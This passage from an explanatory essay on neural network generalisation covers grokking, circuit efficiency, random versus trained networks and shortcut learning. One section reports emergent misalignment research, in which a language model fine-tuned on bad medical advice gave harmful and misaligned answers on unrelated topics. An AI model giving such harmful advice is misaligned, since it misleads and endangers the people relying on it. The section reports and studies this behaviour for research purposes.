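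Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and accuracy $Q$ on 10,000 new pictures. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk through the space of networks:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using the current estimates of $g$.
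3. Multiply the estimate for the pair of accuracies where the walk now stands by a factor $f$, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. Once the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace $f$ with its square root and continue until $f$ is almost 1.

The second step steers the walk away from pairs of accuracies that many networks share, so that it also visits pairs that few networks share. If it visits all pairs equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers of networks. Several walks ran in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes swapped networks. The longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks.

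For networks with no training errors, the counts had a sharp peak at one level of accuracy on new pictures. A random draw from the fitting networks would almost certainly land near it. Pakman and colleagues compared that peak with gradient descent on all the training examples at once and with SGD on small batches. For the base network, accuracy on new pictures was as follows:

| Pictures | Training examples | Random fitting network | Gradient descent, all examples | SGD, small batches |
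|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over a random fitting network fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper network and a wider one. In every case the advantage was smaller with 600 examples than with 30, but it was still between 5.4 and 13.5 points. The peaks also narrowed as the training set grew, so the fitting networks differed less from one another.

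They conclude that training matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture has more influence as data accumulate. However, in four of the twelve comparisons, the gap widened again between 300 and 600 examples, though the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

The gap in percentage points also narrows partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy, which leaves less room for a difference. With 30 MNIST examples, a random base network that fits them makes about 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent. With 600, it makes about 2.2 times as many. For all three architectures, this ratio rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST. Gradient descent also helped more than doubling the data. In all six combinations of dataset and architecture, a random network that fitted 600 examples was less accurate than one that either gradient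 method had trained on 300.

Gradient descent on all the examples at once did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, with both methods using Adam. Gradient descent's advantage over random networks therefore doesn't require the randomness of small batches, which Pope thought might help to break up shallow circuits.

The experiment has considerable limits. Pakman and colleagues stress that binary weights and networks of moderate size differ from what engineers use. The training method, BinaryConnect, keeps a continuous version of each weight and uses only its sign to compute outputs, so it doesn't move through the binary networks one flip at a time. The largest training set had 600 pictures, about 1% of MNIST, and we can't tell from the narrowing gap whether the advantage would vanish with the full 60,000.

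The size of the training set also doesn't fully explain the earlier disagreement. Pakman and colleagues say the tests by Yang and colleagues used many examples, but those tests used only 250 training pictures for MNIST and 40 points for the spiral. With 300 MNIST pictures, the base network in the binary experiment still did 11.7 points better when trained with SGD than a random network that fit the training data.

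The two groups may be measuring different things. A volume of continuous weights depends on how large the weights may be and how likely each size is. When Mingard and colleagues changed $\sigma_w$ in the tanh network, the typical function changed even though the architecture stayed the same. With binary weights there is no such choice, because every network counts once. A claim about how well typical networks that fit the training data generalise is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution of the weights.

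### Width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, in which a simple network, the product of several matrices, has to recover an unknown matrix from partial information. They prove that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width. They believe their result for wide networks is the first proof that a network needs gradient descent to generalise well.

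Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its top row, 3 at the start of its bottom row, and one missing entry. If the table has rank one, its rows are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be 6. Now suppose we fill in the table with the product of two random matrices from a very wide network. Each entry is then a sum of many random terms, and the four entries are almost independent, so keeping only the products that match the three known entries barely helps us predict the fourth.

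A product of many narrow random matrices is close to rank one because one direction comes to dominate. Products that match the three known entries therefore usually have a fourth entry close to 6. Depth thus biases the random network towards low rank, which suits the task, but making the network wider removes this bias. Gradient descent that starts from small weights tends to find low-rank matrices even when the network is wide.

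Most of the experiments also suggest that greater width favours gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found that it helped SGD but not guess and check, and Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the advantage of typical networks. In Pakman and colleagues' experiment, width usually improved the random networks too, but on both datasets, with 300 or 600 examples, SGD's advantage over them was larger in the wider network than in the base one. Depth has a less consistent effect. It helped in the proof and in the spiral task, harmed guess and check in Peleg and Hein's tests, and had mixed effects in the binary networks.

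### What gradient descent could be adding

A random fitting network has never received any reinforcement, so its accuracy can't come from a generality bias of the kind Pope describes. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy. With 30 MNIST examples, the random base network gains 18.5 points over guessing, which is 38% of what gradient descent gains. With 600 examples it gains 65 points, or 83%. So a network can generalise substantially without reinforcement, but this doesn't show that the prior causes 83% of gradient descent's success, since training could reach the same accuracy in another way.

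Random sampling may still favour general circuits for a different reason, which is that a general circuit can constrain the weights less than many memorised entries do. The earlier estimates for modular addition were 200 bits for the rule and 20 for each memorised entry. On the crude assumption that each bit halves the chance that random weights contain the circuit, the rule has a probability of $2^{-200}$, and eleven particular memorised entries together have $2^{-220}$. Among random networks that fit those eleven examples, the rule would be about a million times as common as the separate entries. With more examples this ratio would grow, which fits the rise in the accuracy of random networks as the training set grew.

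The rest of the accuracy, between 5.4 and 13.5 points with 600 examples, comes from training, and there are two obvious explanations. Reinforcement may make circuits that serve many examples stronger than random sampling would. Or gradient descent may have an additional preference for simple functions, like its preference for low-rank matrices. In some simple models the two explanations coincide, because shared gradients lead to the solution with the smallest weight norm.

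Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy but didn't compare the complexity of the random and trained networks, so their results can't separate these explanations. Both kinds of network fit every training example, so each network as a whole has the same coverage. Coverage could differ only in the circuits inside the networks, which no one in these studies examined.

In the Boolean case, Mingard and colleagues found that the complexity they predicted from random networks roughly matched that of the functions SGD learned, so there is little sign that SGD adds a further simplicity bias there. But the match was approximate, and results from 128-row truth tables may be weak evidence about images. If trained image networks turned out to be simpler than random ones that fit the same data, the cause would still be uncertain, because replacing many memorised entries with one general circuit would also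 make them simpler.

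## When memorising and general circuits compete

When a network groks, a general circuit replaces a memorised table during a single training run. Researchers know how the general circuit for addition modulo 113 works, so they can track when it forms and how large its weights are.

### The circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. The network soon fitted all the training pairs but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds.

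The network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face with 113 hours. Adding $b$ means turning $b$ hours further, so the wrap-round at 113 happens by itself. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
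3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The network did this at five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

One frequency would be enough in principle, because the correct answer gets a cosine of 1 and every other answer gets less. But the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998, so the network could hardly be confident. If all five frequencies have equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

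This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then looked back over the training run with two measures. One was the loss when only the five frequencies remained in the output, which shows how far the general circuit had developed. The other was the training loss without those frequencies, which shows how much the network still relied on memorised answers. They found three phases:

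| Passes through the training set | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general circuit grew and gradually took over the training pairs, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. |

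So the jump came after the general circuit had formed. The sum of the squared weights fell slowly in the second phase and sharply in the third.

The winning circuit had higher coverage than any memorised entry because it worked for all 3,831 training pairs. It was also simpler than the whole memorised table by weight norm. However, it wasn't the simplest circuit with that coverage by number of parts, since a circuit with one frequency would have needed fewer. Other networks use many more frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here.

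### Efficiency and the critical data size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a reason why weight decay should favour the general circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with a small weight norm. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

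where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ is the strength of weight decay. Once a network has every training answer right, it can still lower $L_{\text{data}}$ by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. If it contains two circuits that both give the right answers, it can keep the same confidence with smaller weights by relying more on the efficient one.

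On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers. One was right everywhere, and the other was right on the training data but confidently wrong elsewhere. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the general table was more efficient and slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When the general table was less efficient, it never took over. When both tables were equally quick to learn, accuracy on new data rose without a delay. This shows that the conditions are sufficient, although the tables were there from the start and real circuits have to form during training.

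As with the list and the rule compared earlier, memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. There should therefore be a critical data size at which the two are equally efficient. Training should favour memorising below that size and the general circuit above it.

The earlier weight-decay model, with a private weight $a$ for each of $m$ examples and a shared weight $c$, can show how this works. Suppose each private weight is a memorised entry with a squared norm of $a^2$, and the shared weight is a general circuit with a squared norm of $Gc^2$, where $G$ stands for how expensive the general circuit is. If the target is 1 and weight decay is weak, training settles close to the smallest value of

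$$m a^2 + G c^2 \quad\text{with}\quad a + c = 1$$

which gives $c/a = m/G$. With $G = 1{,}000$, the general circuit supplies a third of each output when there are 500 examples and two thirds when there are 2,000. If the memorised entries favour wrong answers on new data, as in the simulation, the network's answers change from wrong to right when $c$ overtakes $a$. That happens at $m = G$, so accuracy can jump even though the weights change gradually. The general circuit wins when its coverage is large compared with its cost.

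### Four predictions

To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained some on random labels, which forces a network to memorise. They trained others on large sets of correct sums and kept those in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric circuit. As predicted, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same confidence when the training set was larger, while the general networks needed the same norm at every size. Efficiency also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones.

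The theory also predicts a reversal that no one had reported before, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They took networks that had already learned the rule from the complete table and continued training them on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other pairs fell sharply, as predicted, to almost zero.

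Their third prediction was that the strength of weight decay would not affect the size at which this happens. Stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more, but it doesn't change which one is more efficient. The curves for different strengths were almost identical.

Finally, a network near the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits, though the theory doesn't require this. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with partial accuracy on new pairs, and one of these reached 83%. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before learning the full rule.

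Varma and colleagues chose those sizes to be slightly above their estimate of the critical size. That estimate is far larger than the 30 pairs at which a 200-bit rule becomes shorter than a list of answers. A rule that is short as a program can therefore need a large weight norm in a network, and the two measures give very different thresholds for when the rule counts as simpler.

Ungrokking is the clearest case here in which the winning circuit had no advantage in coverage. Suppose a network that already has the general circuit continues training on 500 pairs. Memorisation replaces the general circuit because the 500 memorised entries together have a smaller weight norm than the rule, and they cover the same pairs. If more frequent reinforcement decided the outcome, the general circuit should survive, since it applies to all 500 pairs and each memorised entry applies to only one.

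### How much depends on the weight norm?

The account's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another method with a similar purpose, but Power and colleagues had seen it without weight decay, after a very long delay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves that, in its model, generalisation can be delayed without weight decay. In that model, a penalty on the weights can change the delay or determine whether the network can reach a given accuracy.

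The strength of weight decay affects whether a network generalises and how long it takes. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths on arithmetic modulo 97. At strengths of 0.01 and below, no run generalised in the time allowed. Every run generalised at strengths between 0.1 and 1, and the average time at 1 was about a sixth of that at 0.1. Only three runs generalised at 2, and none did at 5. A preference for small weights can therefore be too strong for the network to learn the rule.

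Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours setting many weights to exactly zero. Another favours low-rank matrices. Both produced grokking on addition modulo 97. With the first penalty, the network generalised even though the ordinary weight norm rose during training. The delay before generalisation was roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, so halving either one roughly doubled the delay.

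They also studied a linear problem in which the true solution has only a few non-zero weights. The penalty on absolute values led to that solution after a delay. Ordinary weight decay produced a sudden change in the error on new data, but the network still didn't find the right solution. The penalty has to favour a property of the general solution, and a small weight norm is only one such property. In the successful runs, the winning solution was simpler by the measure that the penalty used. This supports the idea of efficiency but gives weight norm no special role in it.

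Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested how the weight norm affects generalisation in networks trained on modular addition. Networks trained freely generalised when the norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level. The networks generalised at every level they tested from 15% below that value to 15% above it, but took longer at higher norms. By the fitted curve, a norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time to generalise. A small norm therefore helps these networks learn the rule faster, but they can learn it without one. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, weakened the link between the norm and the delay.

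*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the effect to the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights, which rises as the weights shrink. In its experiments, networks held at a constant norm learned the rule quickly and reliably. This can't fully explain the results of Truong and colleagues, because changing the learning rate itself altered their times only about twofold, while changing the norm altered them about nineteenfold.

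The account also requires the general circuit to be slower to learn. Song and Ye (2026) tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. For each size, they measured how long the network took to learn the rule and how long it took to memorise the same number of random labels. Small networks learned the rule without any delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorised much faster, and consistent grokking began at about the size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. The predicted size was typically about 48% too high, but across the ten primes they tested, the predicted sizes were in almost the same order as the actual ones.

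These networks show that a general circuit can win without first displacing a memorised table. Song and Ye acknowledge that their measure of the time to learn the rule is imperfect, because a network may also memorise some answers while it learns.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions whether a new circuit replaces the old one. It finds that transformers reasoning with memorised facts follow the same reasoning paths before and after grokking, and it describes grokking as connecting those facts to a circuit that already exists. This may be compatible with the results on modular addition, where the general circuit was also present before accuracy jumped. But the memorised answers disappeared in modular addition, while a network that reasons about facts has to keep them.

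### Merging circuits or coming upon a rule

Before most of this evidence existed, Quintin Pope and Rohin Shah, later a joint lead author of the efficiency paper, disagreed about grokking. Shah argued that a function that memorises the data is complicated, so gradient descent gets the network only to, say, 95% confidence in the right answers. Gradient descent then moves more or less at random until it finds the much simpler general function, and the network's confidence quickly rises to 99%.

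Pope expected many intermediate steps, in which shallow circuits merge into slightly more general ones, and these merge again until one circuit performs the whole task. He suggested that spikes in the loss during training might mark these mergers. He also thought the switch in Shah's account looks quick only because the usual graphs show training steps on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the rise in accuracy takes up a large part of the run.

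Shah replied that progress would look slow in any case, because once the network has memorised the data, its errors are small and so are its gradients. He proposed testing this by raising the learning rate after grokking had clearly begun. Larger steps should speed up grokking in proportion if the network had already found the general function and only had to strengthen it, but should help less if it still had to combine circuits in sequence.

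A reader tried this on modular addition. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut the second stage from about 1,700 steps to 150, which seemed to support Shah. But the network already got almost half of the test pairs right when it finished fitting the training data. It could have done this just by learning that $a+b$ equals $b+a$, so some of the test pairs may have been too easy.

Other runs pointed in different directions:

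- Pope raised the learning rate after 1,000 steps. With a tenfold increase the network never reached full accuracy on new data, but with a fiftyfold increase it got there sooner than usual. In both runs, accuracy on the training data collapsed first.
- When the reader switched to composing permutations of five objects, no increase helped.
- On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well from the start of training. Switching to the same rate after grokking had begun destroyed the progress.

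Shah gave up the prediction that one could simply multiply the learning rate by ten. Pope doubted that faster learning would have supported one account over the other, since larger steps can speed up almost any process. The runs also differed in task, code and settings, and in some of them the original learning rate may have been too low. Nobody measured circuits in these runs, so the results couldn't show whether a network was merging several circuits or strengthening one.

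The measurements by Nanda and colleagues answer part of the question. The general circuit grew over thousands of passes, so the network didn't suddenly find a finished rule. But weight decay removed the memorised answers, which showed no sign of merging into the circuit. Pope was right that the change is gradual, and Shah was right that the rule displaces the table of memorised answers because the rule is simpler, at least by weight norm. Coverage still matters in this explanation because it determines the size of the table the rule replaces.

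Shah also thought that merging might be how most networks learn. He thought grokking is rare because it requires a task with nothing useful to learn between memorising and the full rule. Varma and colleagues also assume that modular arithmetic is such a task, but they expect real tasks to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

### Low-hanging fruit

If a task offers partial solutions, gradient descent may learn them one at a time. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post from a 2023 research programme, proposes this as an alternative to a preference for simplicity. SGD makes whatever changes lower the loss now. Once it has found a partial solution, it can add to that solution more easily than replace it, even if a simpler one exists elsewhere.

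Suppose one solution consists of two circuits, each of which has 10 settings that must all be right and is useful alone. Another solution is a single circuit with 20 settings, which is useless until all of them are right. If each setting has two options and the learner guesses, finding the two small circuits takes about 2,000 attempts, compared with about a million for the large one. Both solutions have the same total length, so a preference for short descriptions wouldn't distinguish them. The learner would probably find the two small circuits first even if the large one were somewhat shorter than their combined length.

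The post predicts that a network will learn several solutions to the same task if they are about equally hard to learn. It tests this with images that combine a handwritten digit from MNIST with a background pattern that has the same label. A network could classify each image from either the digit or the pattern, which were designed to be about equally complex. The network learned both solutions at similar rates, in separate modules.

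They then changed the weights in a direction that disabled one module and left the other intact. The whole network's loss rose but stayed about ten times lower than the disabled module's. The post explains the rise with a calculation. If each module is certain on 90% of the pictures and guesses among ten labels on the rest, its average loss is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23. If the two modules fail on unrelated pictures, both guess on only 1%, and the network's loss is about 0.023.

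Each module had high coverage, so coverage gives no reason to prefer the digit to the pattern. The network that resulted was more complicated than one with a single module, if we count parts. It is less clear that it was more complicated by weight norm. If a circuit's output is proportional to its weights, and two equally efficient circuits each supply half of the output, their squared norms add up to

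$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12$$

of what one circuit would need alone. A preference for small weights can therefore also lead a network to learn both features. The result counts against a preference for the fewest parts, but not against every kind of simplicity bias. The five frequencies in the addition circuit are a similar case, since each adds confidence that the others can't supply as cheaply.

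The post also reports a problem with its account. In a network trained on modular addition, circuits for different frequencies often formed in pairs or threes. This should rarely happen if a network learns one easy improvement at a time. The MNIST experiment also used two features of similar difficulty, so it doesn't show what happens when one solution is much simpler but harder to reach.

### Broad and narrow solutions in a language model

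In language models, the broader solution can be the unwanted one. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. When those examples contain harmful answers in one subject, the model often starts to give harmful answers in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues mention in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the first results came out found this outcome highly unexpected.

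Turner and Soligo, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They asked why it hadn't learned the narrower rule of giving bad advice only about medicine.

Adding good advice on other subjects didn't solve the problem. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. With twelve good examples for every bad one, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Penalising changes in the model's answers outside medicine, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, did work. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

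This gave them a narrow and a broad solution to compare. They trained both kinds in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal signals, and two sizes of LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The comparison had three parts:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the added weights up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and usually with a smaller norm.
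- **Stability.** They mixed random noise into the weights, using $x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$, where $x$ is the original solution, $y$ is noise at right angles to it and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount. For the same amount of noise, the narrow solution's loss rose more in all three forms.
- **Further training.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The model returned to the broad solution.

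Every training example of bad advice was medical, so both solutions applied to the same examples. A difference in coverage therefore doesn't explain the result, at least during fine-tuning. The broad solution was simpler as measured by the norm of the added weights. It also seems simpler to describe, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice if the question is about medicine".

By another measure, the broad solution changed the model more. Its answers differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, even on medical questions. Turner and Soligo suggest that the original model already represents misalignment in a way that a small change can strongly affect. If so, the broad solution is simple only relative to what the model learned before fine-tuning. That representation might have formed because the model used it for many examples, but Turner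 and Soligo didn't test this.

It is also unclear why the broad solution fits the medical examples better. One participant in the discussion of the results suggested that a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and that occasionally failing to do so makes the loss much higher. Another replied that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare.

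Later work gives reasons to doubt how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it depends on minor features of the training data. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. A common rule, given in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

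The problem of judging answers affects the efficiency and stability tests less, because they use the loss on the training examples. Their results could still depend on accidental features of those examples, such as their length.

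## Can simplicity and coverage be separated?

Some researchers see no need for a cause besides simplicity. In an online discussion in 2024, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote that for anyone who really believes Occam's razor, a learning algorithm generalises exactly to the extent that it approximates a simplicity prior. Such a prior gives simpler functions more weight before the learner sees any data. Larger networks generalise better, so he concluded that they must approximate a simplicity prior more closely. He argued that this is because a larger network can also express algorithms that take more computation, so what it learns depends less on how quickly an algorithm runs and more on how simple it is.

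An opponent objected that theories about programs of varying length don't apply here, because training only adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time. Hubinger replied that it is easy to restrict those theories to algorithms of a fixed size.

A bigger problem is that he infers the simplicity prior from the fact that networks generalise, so the same argument can't be evidence that simplicity is why they generalise. The word "exactly" is also a problem. On some tasks, Teney and colleagues got better results from networks that were less biased towards functions that vary little, so the claim is false if "simple" means varying little. If "simple" means whatever suits the task, the claim is true but explains nothing.

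Pope accepted that random starting weights favour simple functions, and thought that SGD could add a bias towards generality. But he suggested that this second bias might only make learning faster, because general circuits are more likely to be simple, and he noted that SGD is one of the fastest ways to train a network. Trained networks and randomly drawn ones make similar predictions, and he suggested that common patterns in the data could explain this even if their biases differ, because both seem to fit tightly clustered examples more readily than outliers.

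Speed is unlikely to be the only difference, since Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent also produced more accurate networks than random sampling did. But that extra accuracy could come from a further preference for simple functions. (Bennett denies that simplicity is a cause at all, though his own measure can't tell a rule from a memorised table in a classifier.)

### One shared weight and many private ones

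The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It takes the earlier example of a shared input and makes that input stronger or weaker. Suppose $n$ training examples all use one shared weight $s$, and example $i$ also has a private weight $m_i$. The network's output for example $i$ is

$$a\,s + m_i$$

and the target is always 1. The number $a$ is the strength of the shared input. A private weight can only memorise its own example, so on new data the network has nothing to rely on but $a\,s$.

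All the weights start at zero, so every example has the same error $r$ throughout training, and all the private weights have the same value $m$. Each example pushes its private weight in proportion to $r$ and the shared weight in proportion to $a\,r$. Since all $n$ examples push the shared weight, $s = a\,n\,m$ at every moment. Training ends when $a\,s + m = 1$, and the shared part of the answer is then

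$$a\,s = \frac{a^2 n}{1 + a^2 n}$$

We can also ignore training and look for the solution with the smallest weight norm by minimising $s^2 + n m^2$ subject to $a\,s + m = 1$. Substituting $m = 1 - a\,s$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $s = a\,n\,(1 - a\,s)$, which is the same solution.

| Examples $n$ | Strength $a$ | Shared part of the answer | Learning speed per pass (memorising alone = 1) |
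|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 5 |

In this model, reinforcement by many examples and a preference for small weights are two descriptions of one mechanism. Reinforcement describes how the weights move and the small norm describes where they end up, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two causes the network to generalise.

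Coverage and availability are still separate quantities. Coverage is the number of examples $n$ that the shared circuit applies to, and availability is $a^2$, which measures how easily the network can use the circuit. With the same 100 examples, the shared circuit supplies 99% of the answer when $a = 1$ but only 20% when $a = 0.05$. Four examples at $a = 1$ have the same effect as 1,600 at $a = 0.05$. Producing an output $c$ through the shared weight takes a squared norm of $c^2/a^2$, so availability is inversely proportional to the squared norm needed for a given output, which is the measure used in the account of circuit efficiency.

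The last column of the table, $1 + a^2 n$, is the speed at which the error falls when each example gets one small step per pass through the training set. Pope's suggestion about speed is therefore right here, but coverage also changes the result. The speed depends on what we count as a step. If every step instead uses the average gradient over all the examples, the shared weight starts to grow at the same speed however many examples there are, and the private weights grow $n$ times more slowly, so coverage helps the general circuit only by slowing the private weights.

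The model also separates coverage from the frequency of reinforcement. If we show one example ten times in every pass, its private weight grows faster at first, but once training has removed every error, all the weights have the same values as they would without the repetition. This is because gradient descent from zero always reaches the smallest-norm solution here, and repeating an example doesn't change which solutions fit. Adding new examples that use the shared weight does change the final weights. With weight decay or early stopping, repetition could also leave a lasting difference.

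Real networks have many layers, so they may not behave this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether coverage and ease of use act independently in them.

### Predictivity and availability

Much of the evidence comes from research on shortcut features, which are easy to use and give the right label for most training examples but fail when conditions change. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a blue background, which often appears in pictures of boats. A network that relies on blue to identify boats will do well on similar pictures but may miss a boat in a dry dock.

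In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. For a circuit that uses only one feature, predictivity is the share of the training set that the circuit covers. They point out that strength, an earlier measure by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, mixes the two properties.

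To vary them independently, they built artificial datasets in which each example had two hidden numbers. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, while the sign of the shortcut number matched it between 50% and 90% of the time. They multiplied each number by its own random direction, a vector of 100 values, and gave the network the sum of the two results. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution by a constant, such as 64.

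They trained networks on 3,200 examples and then tested them on 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, spread evenly over the range. Because the two numbers were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely partly on the shortcut. They therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier.

When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. It was clear in networks with ReLU or tanh neurons, but networks without a nonlinear activation function had hardly any.

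Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with two layers. In the ReLU case, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

where $a$ is the amplification of a feature and $\mu$ grows with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time therefore needs only about 24% more amplification than the core feature to have the greater influence. The derivation uses several approximations, and it predicts the direction of the bias much better than its size. Still, it has the same form as the weight model, in which availability and coverage multiply each other.

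Their result for linear networks seems to conflict with that model, which is linear and depends strongly on availability. The results probably differ because they had 3,200 examples and only 100 inputs. With so much data there is one best linear fit, and a network can cancel a 64-fold larger input with a 64-fold smaller weight. The weight model has more weights than examples, so many solutions fit the data equally well and availability determines which one is selected.

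Amplification is also an unusual kind of simplicity, because multiplying a feature by 64 reduces the weights a network needs without shortening the program that computes the label from it. The researchers therefore tried a second kind of availability, which they call nesting. They passed a feature through layers of a random network, so that recovering it took a more complicated calculation. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

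The same effects appeared in images. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square each gave information about the label. An 18-layer image network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset that shows land and water birds against land and water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the networks lost much more accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds than the best possible classifier would. Making the bird larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, helped the networks recognise the bird.

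These experiments show that availability has an effect beyond that of coverage, since networks sometimes rely on the feature with lower coverage. They also show that coverage matters when availability is held fixed. But any sensible learner would favour a more predictive feature, so the second result doesn't show that reinforcement is responsible.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* separates simplicity from coverage in a theory of linear regression, with one quantity for how closely the shortcut follows the core feature and another for how simple the shortcut is. "Simple" means that the shortcut varies strongly along some direction of the input, which is close to what Hermann and colleagues call amplification. The paper also proves that using a shortcut can improve accuracy on new data from the same source, so a shortcut is a failure of generalisation only when the new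 data differ from the training data in a particular way.

### Varying complexity and frequency

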